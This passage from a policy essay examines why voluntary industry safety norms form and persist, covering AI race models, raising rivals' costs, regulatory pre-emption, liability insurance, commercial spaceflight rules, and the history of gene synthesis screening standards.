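Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

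| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and in the first and third rows it never makes the race safer. In the second row, however, a race with five teams is safer than one with two when μ is 5. This happens because teams that know only their own capability take risks mainly if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

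The model partly supports the benign version, since two teams often choose more safety than five without any agreement between them. But enmity between the teams matters as much as their number. In the no-information case, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, because enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e·n*) is 2 in both. Consolidation may therefore not improve safety if it leaves two bitter rivals. The model also doesn't explain who writes a norm, since each team chooses its own level of safety and no team starts out larger than the rest.

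The third row also complicates the argument about monitoring, because teams that know each other's capabilities face more danger than teams that know nothing. Firms can in principle inspect each other's precautions without comparing their technical progress, but it may be difficult to reveal precautions without also revealing something about that progress.

### Rules that rivals can't afford

In the critical version of this view, large firms set norms to raise their rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from an increase in its competitors' costs even if its own costs also rise. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later, this strategy need not begin with a loss, and it can benefit the firm even if no competitor leaves the market. One of their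 examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. The dominant firm chooses its price *p* and how strongly to pursue a cost-raising strategy *a* in order to maximise

p·x − C(x, a), where x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here *x* is the dominant firm's output, *C* its cost, *D* the total demand and *S* the amount the small firms supply. When the strategy raises the small firms' costs, they supply less at any given price, which leaves more demand for the dominant firm. The strategy is profitable if the dominant firm can sell the same amount as before while raising its price by more than its average cost rises.

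For example, suppose a leader sells 8 million devices, and a new testing rule adds $1 to its average cost per device and $20 to the small firms'. The small firms cut production, and the price rises by $6. The leader then earns an extra $5 per device, or $40 million, without selling any more. If buyers could easily switch to another product, the price might not rise, and the leader would lose $8 million. The strategy therefore works best where customers have few alternatives.

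Many safety practices impose a fixed cost, which a firm has to pay however little it sells. If a rule requires every firm to run a $20 million audit programme, the programme costs 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $20 billion and 40 percent for one with sales of $50 million. If both earned a 10 percent profit before the rule, the large firm's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.98 billion, while the small firm's $5 million profit becomes a $15 million loss. The large firm can spread the cost over far more sales, which is the same advantage Klepper's large car makers had in research.

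Hviid and Olczak note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost, by contrast, gives a small firm no reason to produce less as long as it stays in business, so the price may hardly change at first. The leader benefits once some small firms close or potential competitors decide not to enter.

An article in the *Cato Review of Business & Government* argued that the theory was no more valid than the predatory-pricing theories that economists had largely abandoned. A firm's motive to burden its rivals also doesn't prove that it acted on that motive, since almost any useful safety rule costs money and will burden some firms more than others. But the mere suspicion that a rule is meant to hurt rivals can stop a norm from forming. After investigators found a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some of the state's clothing companies tried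 to form an alliance against such conditions. Yue and Ingram recount that the efforts failed because competitors saw them as another way of competing.

The two motives can also lead a company to support the same rule. A leader that has spent $100 million on its own safety can still suffer from an accident at a firm with 2 percent of the market, so it has an honest reason to want the small firm to follow the practice too. The leader can't force the small firm to do so, partly because competition law limits what firms may do together, so it may ask the government for a compulsory standard. Lenox suggests this as one solution to free riding, but warns that it also allows leading firms to create barriers to entry.

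### Exemptions, shared tools and dominance

A size threshold weakens the critical argument. If the audit rule applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, the firm with $50 million pays nothing, so the rule no longer shuts out newcomers. It may still discourage growth, because a firm that has just crossed the threshold pays 4 percent of its revenue. And if small firms can cause large accidents, the threshold exempts some of the firms whose failures could hurt everyone.

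Shared tools can lower costs without this gap. If $15 million of the $20 million audit programme goes to designing tests and writing software, and a leader publishes the tests and software for free, the small firm pays only $5 million, or 10 percent of its revenue. As a share of revenue, that is still a hundred times what the leader pays, but without the tools it would be four hundred times. Where design is nearly all of the cost, sharing can remove most of the small firm's disadvantage.

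The benign version is weaker when one firm becomes so dominant that its customers have nowhere else to go. A monopolist bears all the damage to its industry's reputation, which would make it the most careful owner if the damage stayed the same size, but the damage is smaller when angry customers can't leave. If a firm has 90 percent of such a market, the same scandal might cost the industry only $100 million. The firm would lose $90 million, which isn't enough to justify the $100 million programme. The firm with 40 percent of a competitive market stood to lose $400 million, so it had a much stronger reason to pay. Consolidation may therefore strengthen the motive to protect safety up to a point and then weaken it, unless courts or governments can impose a cost that customers can't.

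### How to tell the two motives apart

A leading firm's support for a strict rule, or its opposition to exempting small firms, is weak evidence of its motive, because both versions of the view predict these positions. Its response to a proposal that keeps the rule's protection but removes most of the cost to its rivals is better evidence. For example, the proposal could have large firms pay for small firms' audits.

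If the leader stands to lose $400 million in a scandal, it should be willing to pay for a small competitor's entire $20 million audit as long as this cuts the chance of a scandal by more than 5 percentage points. If it wants to drive the competitor out, the subsidy defeats the purpose. A leader that backs the rule but resists every cheaper way for small firms to comply is probably more interested in burdening them than in preventing a scandal. Offering a subsidy is weaker evidence of good intent, because a firm might offer a small one to make an exclusionary rule look fair.

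The New York Clearing House came close to such a test in the panic of 1907. Trust companies, which had originally managed the fortunes of the wealthy, had competed with banks for deposits and loans since the late 1890s. They did not belong to the clearing house, and it refused to help them when the panic came. According to Yue and Ingram, the refusal made the crisis significantly worse. *The Failure of Private Regulation* (Yue, Luo and Ingram, 2013) argues more generally that such bodies are less able to regulate a market when powerful elites control who benefits.

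The clearing house could keep its members prudent only by denying help to banks that didn't share the burden, so its refusal to help the trust companies in 1907 doesn't prove that the banks wanted to harm their competitors. But the panic threatened confidence in banks as well as trust companies, so a group concerned only with that confidence would have had a strong reason to lend.

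## The view that norms hold only under outside pressure

On the third view, a voluntary norm lasts only while someone outside the industry penalizes firms for abandoning it. An early developer or a large firm that survives consolidation can lose its reasons for keeping a safety practice, for example when a founder sells the company or when customers stop asking about accidents after a few quiet years. Early developers may still draft the norm and large firms may still negotiate its details, but neither group determines whether anyone follows it ten years later.

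### Who leaves and who joins

Suppose ten equal firms each spend $3 million a year on a safety practice. Each firm that follows it raises public trust in the industry, which adds $0.4 million to the profits of all ten firms. If all ten take part, each spends $3 million and gains $4 million. But a firm that quits saves $3 million and loses only $0.4 million, so each has an incentive to free ride. If three quit, the other seven each spend $3 million to gain $2.8 million, which leaves them worse off than if no firm followed the practice. A penalty of more than $2.6 million for quitting would keep all ten in.

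Sometimes an industry can impose the penalty itself. The New York Clearing House did so by threatening to expel members, who needed its system to settle payments. Few trade associations control anything their members need as badly.

Free riding drives careful firms out of a voluntary programme. The programme can also attract careless firms through adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people it was least meant for. Suppose a safety label costs $1 million and adds $0.5 million to the profits of a firm that customers already trust, but $3 million to those of a firm they don't know or have doubts about. If nobody checks the applicants, trusted firms won't bother with the label and careless firms will buy it as cover. If inspectors make a careless firm spend $4 million on repairs before it qualifies, that firm loses money by applying, while an unknown but careful firm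 still gains $2 million.

Something like this seems to have happened with TRUSTe, an organisation that certified the privacy practices of websites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared its seals with safety ratings from the service SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board he sat. In a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, 5.4 percent of those with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of the rest. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sets of figures could be right, since a certifier can reject 12 percent of applicants and still certify a worse group than average if the applicants were worse to begin with.

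### Restraint that averts a law

Firms often restrain themselves because they expect a legislature to restrain them otherwise. Suppose a law would cost an industry 10 and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 5. Voluntary measures that cost 3 would cut the chance to 10 percent. The industry would then expect to pay 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, so the measures are worth taking. But if an election reduces the chance of a law to 20 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of 2, and the industry would save money by dropping the measures.

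Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this reasoning into a model of pollution control. Their 1998 working paper describes three stages. Firms choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which the firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Consumers stay out of politics if

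U_N(Z) ≥ U_I(Z) − f

Here Z is the voluntary cut in pollution, U_N is a consumer's welfare without a political contest, U_I is their welfare after a contest and the lobbying it requires, and f is their share of the fixed cost of getting informed and organised. Firms avoid a contest at the lowest cost by choosing the smallest Z that satisfies this condition.

If organising to press for a law is very expensive, consumers pose no threat and firms do nothing. As organising becomes cheaper, firms have to offer more voluntary measures. If it becomes too cheap, they may abandon those measures and risk legislation, because satisfying consumers would cost more than contesting the law. The model therefore predicts most self-restraint when the threat of a law is credible but expensive to carry out.

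Free riding narrows the range of threats that produce restraint. If ten equal firms share the costs in the numerical example, each pays 0.3 for the measures and would lose 1 if the law passed. If each firm's contribution lowers the chance of a law by 4 percentage points, contributing saves that firm only 0.04, so no firm contributes on its own. But if legislators will hold back only when all ten take part, and the other nine do, a firm's contribution lowers the chance by 40 points and saves it 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it pays.

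Consolidation makes it easier for firms to coordinate, but it also affects how strict a law the political contest would produce, and therefore how much the firms must offer to avoid it. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Seema Arora and Tim Cason that found voluntary pollution cuts were more likely in unconcentrated industries. This finding fits poorly with the view that large surviving firms sustain norms.

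Maxwell and colleagues tested their main prediction on 17 toxic chemicals with no regulatory limits on their release. From 1987, a federal law required American manufacturers to report such releases, and by 1992 releases of the 17 had fallen by 40 percent. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers treated higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency added a voluntary programme for the same chemicals. Releases of the 17 fell by 42 percent over the next three years, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that firms had to report.

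These results are consistent with the model, but they don't show that firms were trying to avert a law. Nobody collected the figures before 1987, so it is impossible to say how much difference the reporting requirement made. Firms in a state with many conservationists may also face more boycotts and lawsuits. Innes and Sam (2008) list both as possible reasons for voluntary pollution cuts, along with the hope of fewer government inspections. All of these are outside pressures, so the evidence supports the general view better than it supports the narrower claim that firms act to avert a law.

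### When restraint fades and whom it benefits

The model assumes that voluntary restraint is binding. Maxwell and colleagues give the examples of a firm that builds pollution control into its production technology and one that sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts timber, commitments that are hard to reverse once the threat has passed. A firm that has only published a policy can drop it, and in the model it has no reason to keep a policy that is expensive to follow. Such self-restraint may therefore last only as long as the political attention that produced it.

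Under the model's assumptions, the public gains when firms avert a law through voluntary measures. Suppose the law would be worth 12 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 2 and succeed half the time. Without voluntary measures, campaigning is worth 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 4. If voluntary measures already give the public 8, the law would add only 4, and a half chance of gaining 4 just covers the campaign's cost. To avert the campaign, the industry therefore has to offer at least 8, twice what the public could have expected from campaigning.

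The public can lose, however, if voluntary measures make the campaign less likely to succeed, perhaps because legislators conclude that the industry has dealt with the problem. If the chance of success falls to 10 percent, a campaign would bring the public at most 1.2 on average and still cost 2. The public would give up the campaign even if the measures were worth only 1, and would end up with 1 instead of 4. This cannot happen in the model, where voluntary measures affect how much each side spends on lobbying but not what a given amount of lobbying achieves. In practice, legislators often treat an industry's own programme as a reason to wait.

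Governments can also settle for weak programmes because they can't get anything stronger. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may use voluntary agreements when political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. Such an agreement may be better than nothing, but the industry has agreed to it without facing a serious threat of stricter measures.

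### Accidents, customers, investors and staff

An accident suddenly makes a law more likely and may frighten customers away. It can also persuade firms that had ignored each other's safety for years to start policing one another, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But this pressure comes only after someone has been hurt, and the attention fades. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites researchers who argue that even the nuclear operators needed a standing threat of stricter regulation to keep policing one another.

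Customers press hardest for safety when they are the likely victims. Someone buying a power tool has much more reason to ask whether it has a guard than someone buying a chemical has to ask what leaked into the river near the plant. Trout therefore expects markets to do more about accidents that harm customers than about those that harm third parties. A large customer can go further than a household by writing a safety practice into its contracts and sending auditors. Most suppliers will probably comply if it buys a third of the industry's output, but it can also stop asking when money is short.

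Investors need information before they can exert pressure. When the American government first published firms' toxic releases in 1989, the share prices of the reporting firms fell. The firms whose prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry, according to research cited by Maxwell and colleagues. Investors were reacting to comparable figures that every firm had to publish, so a government had to act before they could.

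Staff often know better than any outsider whether a company follows its own rules. They can refuse to work on a project, complain to a regulator or leave for a competitor. Their influence depends on how hard they are to replace, and it may weaken as the industry consolidates and they have fewer other employers to choose from. They are only partly an outside pressure, since their pay may depend on the product they want to delay.

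### When insurers improve safety

An insured firm may take less care because it has less to lose from an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. But an insurer that has to pay for accidents may inspect the firm, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, tried to determine when insurance makes firms more careful overall. His article mostly synthesizes earlier theory and case studies.

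Insurers can improve matters only if firms would otherwise take too little care. Firms often do so because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the firm expects to lose only $0.5 million. A precaution that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected damage but save the firm only $0.25 million, so the firm won't pay for it. If the firm had to insure the full $1 billion at a fair price, the precaution would cut its annual premium from $10 million to $5 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

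This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution and the firm is required to buy the policy. A firm with a choice would be unlikely to pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.5 million. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve their behaviour.

Rare, very large accidents give insurers the most reason to act. Insurance seems to have had little benefit for frequent, minor pollution, or even to have made firms more careless, but studies of oil spills and leaking storage tanks found that it reduced harm. Insurers also give more attention to a few large policies than to many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share.

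A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, tends to prevent losses better than an investor-owned insurer, because the people who would pay for an accident can also watch each other. Specialist insurers also prevent losses well because they employ people who understand the technology. Competition can discourage insurers from this work, since one that teaches a customer to avoid accidents may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Insurers can overcome this by working together, as American car insurers did when they funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

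An insurer can also save money by reducing lawsuits instead of accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. Trout argues that strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, leaves less room for such tactics. Under a negligence rule, courts in practice judge a firm largely against the best practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may then enforce the existing norm on every firm but resist any attempt to raise it. It may oppose a new safety device, for example, because one firm's adoption of it would make all the others look careless.

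New technologies are hard to insure because nobody has records of past losses. Insurers usually respond by selling small policies and waiting for data, or by leaving the market if the possible losses are too large, as many did with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Trout expects the same for catastrophic AI accidents. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but he thinks the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. He hopes this would push them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. But the developers would then own the insurer that was supposed to discipline them, so it would stay strict only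 under government pressure.

### Passenger safety in commercial spaceflight

In American commercial spaceflight, by contrast, Congress deliberately removed one of these pressures. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules for the safety of people on board private spacecraft, at first for eight years. It hoped to spare a young industry the burden of regulation while companies gained experience. Companies have to tell passengers about the risks in writing, and the FAA can still set requirements for crew and restrict a design or practice that has caused or nearly caused a serious injury. Congress has extended the limit several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, updated in November 2026.

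The industry did try to write its own standards, as leaders of the effort described in a 2019 SpaceNews article. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade association, first drafted documents itself, but realised that they needed wider participation to count as consensus standards. After several attempts it joined ASTM International, which set up a spaceflight committee that first met in April 2017. The committee published its first standard in February 2019, about fourteen years after Congress had imposed the limit. The standard came from the spaceports subcommittee and covered storing and handling liquid rocket propellants. In the same article, the leaders complained that two other bodies had published a competing standard without any input from commercial space companies.

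Progress on passenger safety remained slow. In 2023 the FAA told Congress that the industry's standards were "not as advanced as expected", and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, made a similar criticism in 2024. The FAA's recommended practices, which it revised in 2023 for the first time since 2014, are voluntary. FLYING's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* describes a 25-member committee that the FAA set up in 2023 to consider future rules, with members from the agency and companies such as SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic. In April 2025 the committee concluded that there was no urgent need for a new safety framework. It argued that standards might simply be developing as slowly as the industry was growing.

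The committee has a point, because GAO found only seven operators that had flown people by December 2022 or planned to before 2026, and a standard written for seven different vehicles might have suited none of them. Slow standard-writing also did not lead to obvious disaster. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial mission, although a pilot died in a test flight in 2014. Companies also had good reason to protect passengers without a regulator, since the passengers are their customers.

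Still, the episode shows how removing the threat of regulation can weaken the incentive to write rules. Supporters of the limit argue that regulation should wait until the industry has developed consensus standards. If Congress accepts this, a company that wants to postpone regulation has no reason to help finish those standards quickly. In the pre-emption model's terms, lobbying for an extension was a cheaper way than restraint to avoid a law.

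Congress can still extend the limit again. Even if it lets the limit end in 2028, there might be no comprehensive passenger rules until about 2033, unless an accident leads to earlier rules. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported an FAA estimate that a final rule might take about five years from the end of the limit. The FAA also closed its commercial space advisory committee in 2025, so it has no standing body through which companies can advise it on those rules.

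### Questions that divide the three views

The three views disagree about when rules written by small firms survive. The first predicts that they will survive if later firms have built on them, and the second that they will survive if they suit the leading firms. The third predicts that they will disappear unless a customer, insurer or government asks for them. Gene synthesis is a test case because small firms in that industry wrote screening rules before any law required them.

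Another dispute is whether industry programmes change what firms do. If imitation and professional habit are strong, members should improve even when nobody checks them. If adverse selection is strong, members may be no safer than non-members, and possibly less safe. Comparing members with non-members can settle this, but membership figures can't. Some such comparisons exist for the chemical and nuclear power industries.

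It is also unclear what fixes a norm in place. Compatible equipment, industry leaders' interests and outside penalties can all make a norm hard to abandon, and they often operate together. The best evidence comes from cases where one of them disappears. If firms keep a practice after a government repeals the law behind it or an insurer stops asking for it, outside pressure wasn't the only reason they followed it.

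Finally, joint rule-making may protect the public or the incumbents. Maxwell and colleagues conclude from their model that competition authorities should generally let firms coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts, because firms that act alone will do too little. But the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests that firms could use the same meetings to agree on a rule smaller competitors can't afford.

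## Can small firms' rules survive? The case of gene synthesis

To buy from a gene synthesis company, a scientist enters a DNA sequence on its website, pays by card and receives the DNA by express mail. About 50 companies sold gene-length DNA in 2010, most of them in the United States, Germany and China (Jonathan Tucker, *Double-Edged DNA*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Most of their customers study cells or develop vaccines. But in 2002, scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from purchased DNA, without starting from a live virus, which showed that someone might order DNA to make a weapon.

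Small firms wrote detailed rules for catching such orders, and larger firms then wrote their own. We can therefore make a fairly direct comparison between what the small firms wanted and what they got.

### Blue Heron and the first consortium

Blue Heron Biotechnology, in Bothell, Washington, was one of the first companies to screen. At first it only checked that customers were who they claimed to be. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, it also agreed to try Blackwatch, a program from a Seattle software firm that compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens. If the program found a close match, a Blue Heron expert assessed the sequence and asked what the customer wanted it for.

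By 2010 this process had flagged many pathogen sequences but no customer with malicious intent. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron reviewed the order, decided it was legitimate and filled it.

Many other suppliers were screening by the mid-2000s, but their methods varied and a few refused to screen. They also had reason to worry about new legislation. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2004 American law that made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. Congress defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony. In June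 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London.

That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted to make their screening consistent and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. By October 2007 they had agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Its members had seen the danger to their shared reputation, but apparently none thought it worth paying for a staff. The reporting channel lasted longer, and the government's later guidance also directs companies with unresolved doubts to the FBI.

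### Five German firms write a code

In April 2007 five German companies that had not joined the American-led consortium formed the International Association Synthetic Biology, or IASB. A year later, at a workshop they held in Munich, the members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to share the cost of a screening system. They circulated a draft code of conduct in 2008 and invited comments from the rest of the industry.

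Under the draft, software compared each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences run by the US National Institutes of Health, and a human expert determined the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company had to investigate the customer before making the DNA.

People involved at the time disagreed about how much screening would cost. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, calls it a significant burden, because a PhD biologist might spend up to two hours on an order and the average order was worth only $10,000. Maurer helped write the code, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its cost. Tucker considered screening so cheap that no firm could undercut its competitors by skipping it.

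Both could be right. If the biologist's time costs $100 an hour, a two-hour review adds $200, or 2 percent, to an average order. But only about 1 percent of the market involved pathogen sequences. If 1 percent of orders needed a full review, reviews would add an average of about $2 per order. False alarms would raise that figure, and much of the effort in designing a screening system goes into avoiding them.

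In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper screening method. A computer would check each order against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, and no human expert would identify the close matches. Critics objected that many companies already screened orders more thoroughly. *Nature* called the disagreement a "standards war", and by September the two firms had dropped the proposal.

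This episode does not fit well with the view that large firms decide an industry's rules. The two market leaders wanted a weaker rule and could not get it accepted. They had market power, but they were asking the industry to give up something many of its members already did, and a written draft of the stricter practice was in circulation. They kept pursuing an alternative to the German code and, according to Tucker, later held a series of secret meetings with other large suppliers.

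The IASB finished its code in November 2009 at a second workshop, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported that an automated match had to be "assessed by a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert". The participants couldn't agree on whether companies should also try to work out what an ordered gene does, so the code left that choice to each company. They gave further technical questions to a new expert group. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) describes the group as a panel of biologists and other specialists that would meet regularly and set screening benchmarks.

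All five IASB members adopted the code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon joined them. Maurer counts two Chinese companies among the signers and thinks they signed to keep access to Western customers, especially large drug companies. One such drug company, AstraZeneca, already required its DNA suppliers to screen. It sent observers to the workshop but, according to Maurer, carefully avoided saying how much screening would be enough. Pressure from a big customer therefore helps explain why suppliers wanted a rule, but hardly explains why they chose this one.

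Blue Heron and GENEART declined to sign, though both told Lok they already screened in much the same way. According to Tucker, they objected that the expert group would make key technical decisions without being directly accountable to the companies. John Mulligan of Blue Heron predicted at the workshop that firms might sign different documents but would reach the same result.

### The large firms' protocol

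He was soon proved right. On 19 November 2009, about two weeks after the workshop, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its own screening protocol. Tucker puts their combined share of the world market at over 80 percent, while the IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* puts their share of global capacity at about 80 percent. A handful of small signatories could do little to match that share, as the share-weighted threshold model would suggest.

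The two sets of rules differed much more in how they were administered than in how orders were to be screened. The table draws on the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) for the IGSC's later practice.

| | IASB code | IGSC protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Open to any firm that wished to take part | Private meetings among the largest suppliers |
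| Human review | An expert assesses matches with pathogens | An expert reviews matches, and firms refuse complete viruses and working toxins on a US government list |
| Control of revisions | Technical details go to an expert group | Member companies decide |
| Certification | A website seal, with yearly certification planned | Firms show that they can screen when they join |
| Test orders | Fake orders under consideration as a check | No retesting required after a firm has joined |

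Tucker compared the texts and found them "remarkably similar", differing only in minor details. He thought the important difference was that small American and European firms had lost their say over later changes. The IGSC urged every supplier to adopt its protocol, but only members could revise it, and the consortium invited only companies with "significant business in gene synthesis" to join.

The two texts may have differed more than Tucker thought. The German code required an expert to assess any sequence associated with a pathogen. Epstein and colleagues read the IGSC protocol as limiting follow-up checks to pathogens and toxins that American or European law already regulated. If they are right, the large firms kept human review but applied it to fewer sequences.

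The large firms accepted most of the first document but still wrote a second. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to control their future costs. An outside expert group could later have decided that every doubtful order needed four hours of review instead of two, and the firms with most of the orders would have paid most of the cost. They might also have sincerely believed that companies handling thousands of orders understood screening better than a committee would. These motives are hard to separate because they lead to the same protocol.

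Little evidence suggests that the large firms meant to raise their rivals' costs. The small firms had already volunteered for equally demanding rules, and DNA2.0 and GENEART had at first asked for cheaper ones.

### A weaker standard from the government

American officials began working on their own rules before the German code existed. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards that companies would have to follow. The next June the White House convened a working group, which decided on voluntary guidelines instead. The group worried that binding rules would hold back research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage, and it thought the technology was changing too quickly for formal regulation.

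The Department of Health and Human Services published a draft on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC's announcement. It used "Best Match", in which software compares an order with GenBank and flags the order if the closest match is to a pathogen or toxin on the government's Select Agent List. This was easy and cheap for companies to carry out, but it did not routinely flag dangerous organisms that weren't on the list, so Tucker considered it weaker than either industry standard.

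At a meeting of scientists and policy specialists in January 2010, one participant warned that companies favouring cheap screening would adopt the government's method and that others would then have to follow to stay competitive. The method was voluntary, but the danger came from its official approval, because a supplier that cut back its expert reviews could now tell its customers, and perhaps a court, that it followed federal guidance.

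Maurer writes that the big American firms lobbied heavily for the government's version, and that many executives then argued against further private standards because their companies already did more than the government wanted. He says industry talks on new standards essentially stopped. His source for this is the head of Entelechon, a German firm that led the work on the IASB code, so it's a participant's account of his competitors. Tucker doesn't mention the lobbying, but he does record discussions between officials and industry.

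The final guidance of October 2010 covered more orders than the draft but used essentially the same method. The draft had exempted orders shorter than 200 base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA), and officials removed that exemption. They kept Best Match and the existing lists of controlled agents. Some commenters had asked for a wider database of dangerous sequences, but officials replied that nobody could yet say consistently which other sequences belonged in it. Companies remained free to check for more than the lists covered, and some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than they already met.

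Competition doesn't seem to have weakened the screening rules as feared, at least on paper. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that voluntary compliance with the guidance was pervasive. The IGSC revised its protocol in 2017 and announced that a human expert would still review any order that the software linked to a potentially dangerous sequence (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2018). The large firms thus kept human review, which two of them had tried to abolish in 2009, even though the government guidance would have let them do less.

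However, the weaker guidance may have given the companies less reason to improve their protocol. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* notes that the protocol had changed only once in the decade after its publication. This fits Maurer's account of talks that lost their purpose, although the companies might also have left the protocol alone because it worked well enough.

### Screening from 2010 to 2026

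The IGSC grew from five members to 23 by 2022. It claimed about 80 percent of the world's capacity in 2009, 2018 and 2022. That share was unlikely to stay the same while membership more than quadrupled, so either the market outside the consortium grew just as fast or nobody measured the share again. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium writes that nobody knows what proportion of commercial DNA suppliers screen.

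Coverage is also a poor guide to safety, because a buyer refused by four suppliers can still order from a fifth that doesn't screen. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* reports an independent test in which 24 of 25 providers outside the IGSC shipped fragments of a dangerous virus. Shipping them was legal, but screening to American guidance should have flagged them. The result is strong evidence that the norm had not spread beyond the IGSC, but it can't show how well the IGSC's protocol works because it concerns non-members.

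Screening has also become more expensive relative to the DNA itself. Respondents to the American government's 2020 request for comments pointed out that the price of DNA had fallen steadily while the cost of expert staff had not changed. A $200 review that added 2 percent to a $10,000 order would add 20 percent to a $1,000 one. Tucker's argument that companies gain nothing by defecting depended on screening being cheap. Beal and Alexanian (2025) say in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that firms that screen may struggle to compete with those that don't, partly because customers prefer quick delivery and few questions.

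Governments have come close to making screening compulsory. In 2021 California's legislature passed a bill requiring suppliers operating in the state to screen, but the governor vetoed it, partly to avoid a patchwork of state and federal rules. A narrower 2022 law required the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards. It also required the system to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria, so the industry standard legislators chose to cite was the large firms' protocol.

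Federal guidance addressed some of the criticisms of 2010 only in October 2023. The revised version covers RNA and shorter pieces of DNA, makers of laboratory synthesis machines, and harmful sequences from organisms not on any control list. That month President Biden ordered research agencies to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that screen. Officials published the detailed requirements in September 2024, to take effect on 26 April 2025. Suppliers would mostly have attested to their own compliance. Biden also told two agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests, but neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

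In May 2025 Trump ordered a revision of the requirements, this time with ways to enforce them. His administration repeated in its July AI Action Plan that institutions with federal research funding should have to use suppliers that screen, and that the government should not rely on suppliers' word. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues still called the path forward uncertain. Presidents of both parties had endorsed mandatory screening for publicly funded research, but the United States still had no settled system for enforcing it.

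Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, resembles the American version and is also voluntary. The European Union was still discussing the subject in December 2025, according to Beal and Alexanian, although France had begun to require licences for certain bacterial genes. Export controls in more than 50 countries also give suppliers a legal reason to check what they send abroad, but they cover only listed agents and don't guarantee that anyone screens domestic orders.

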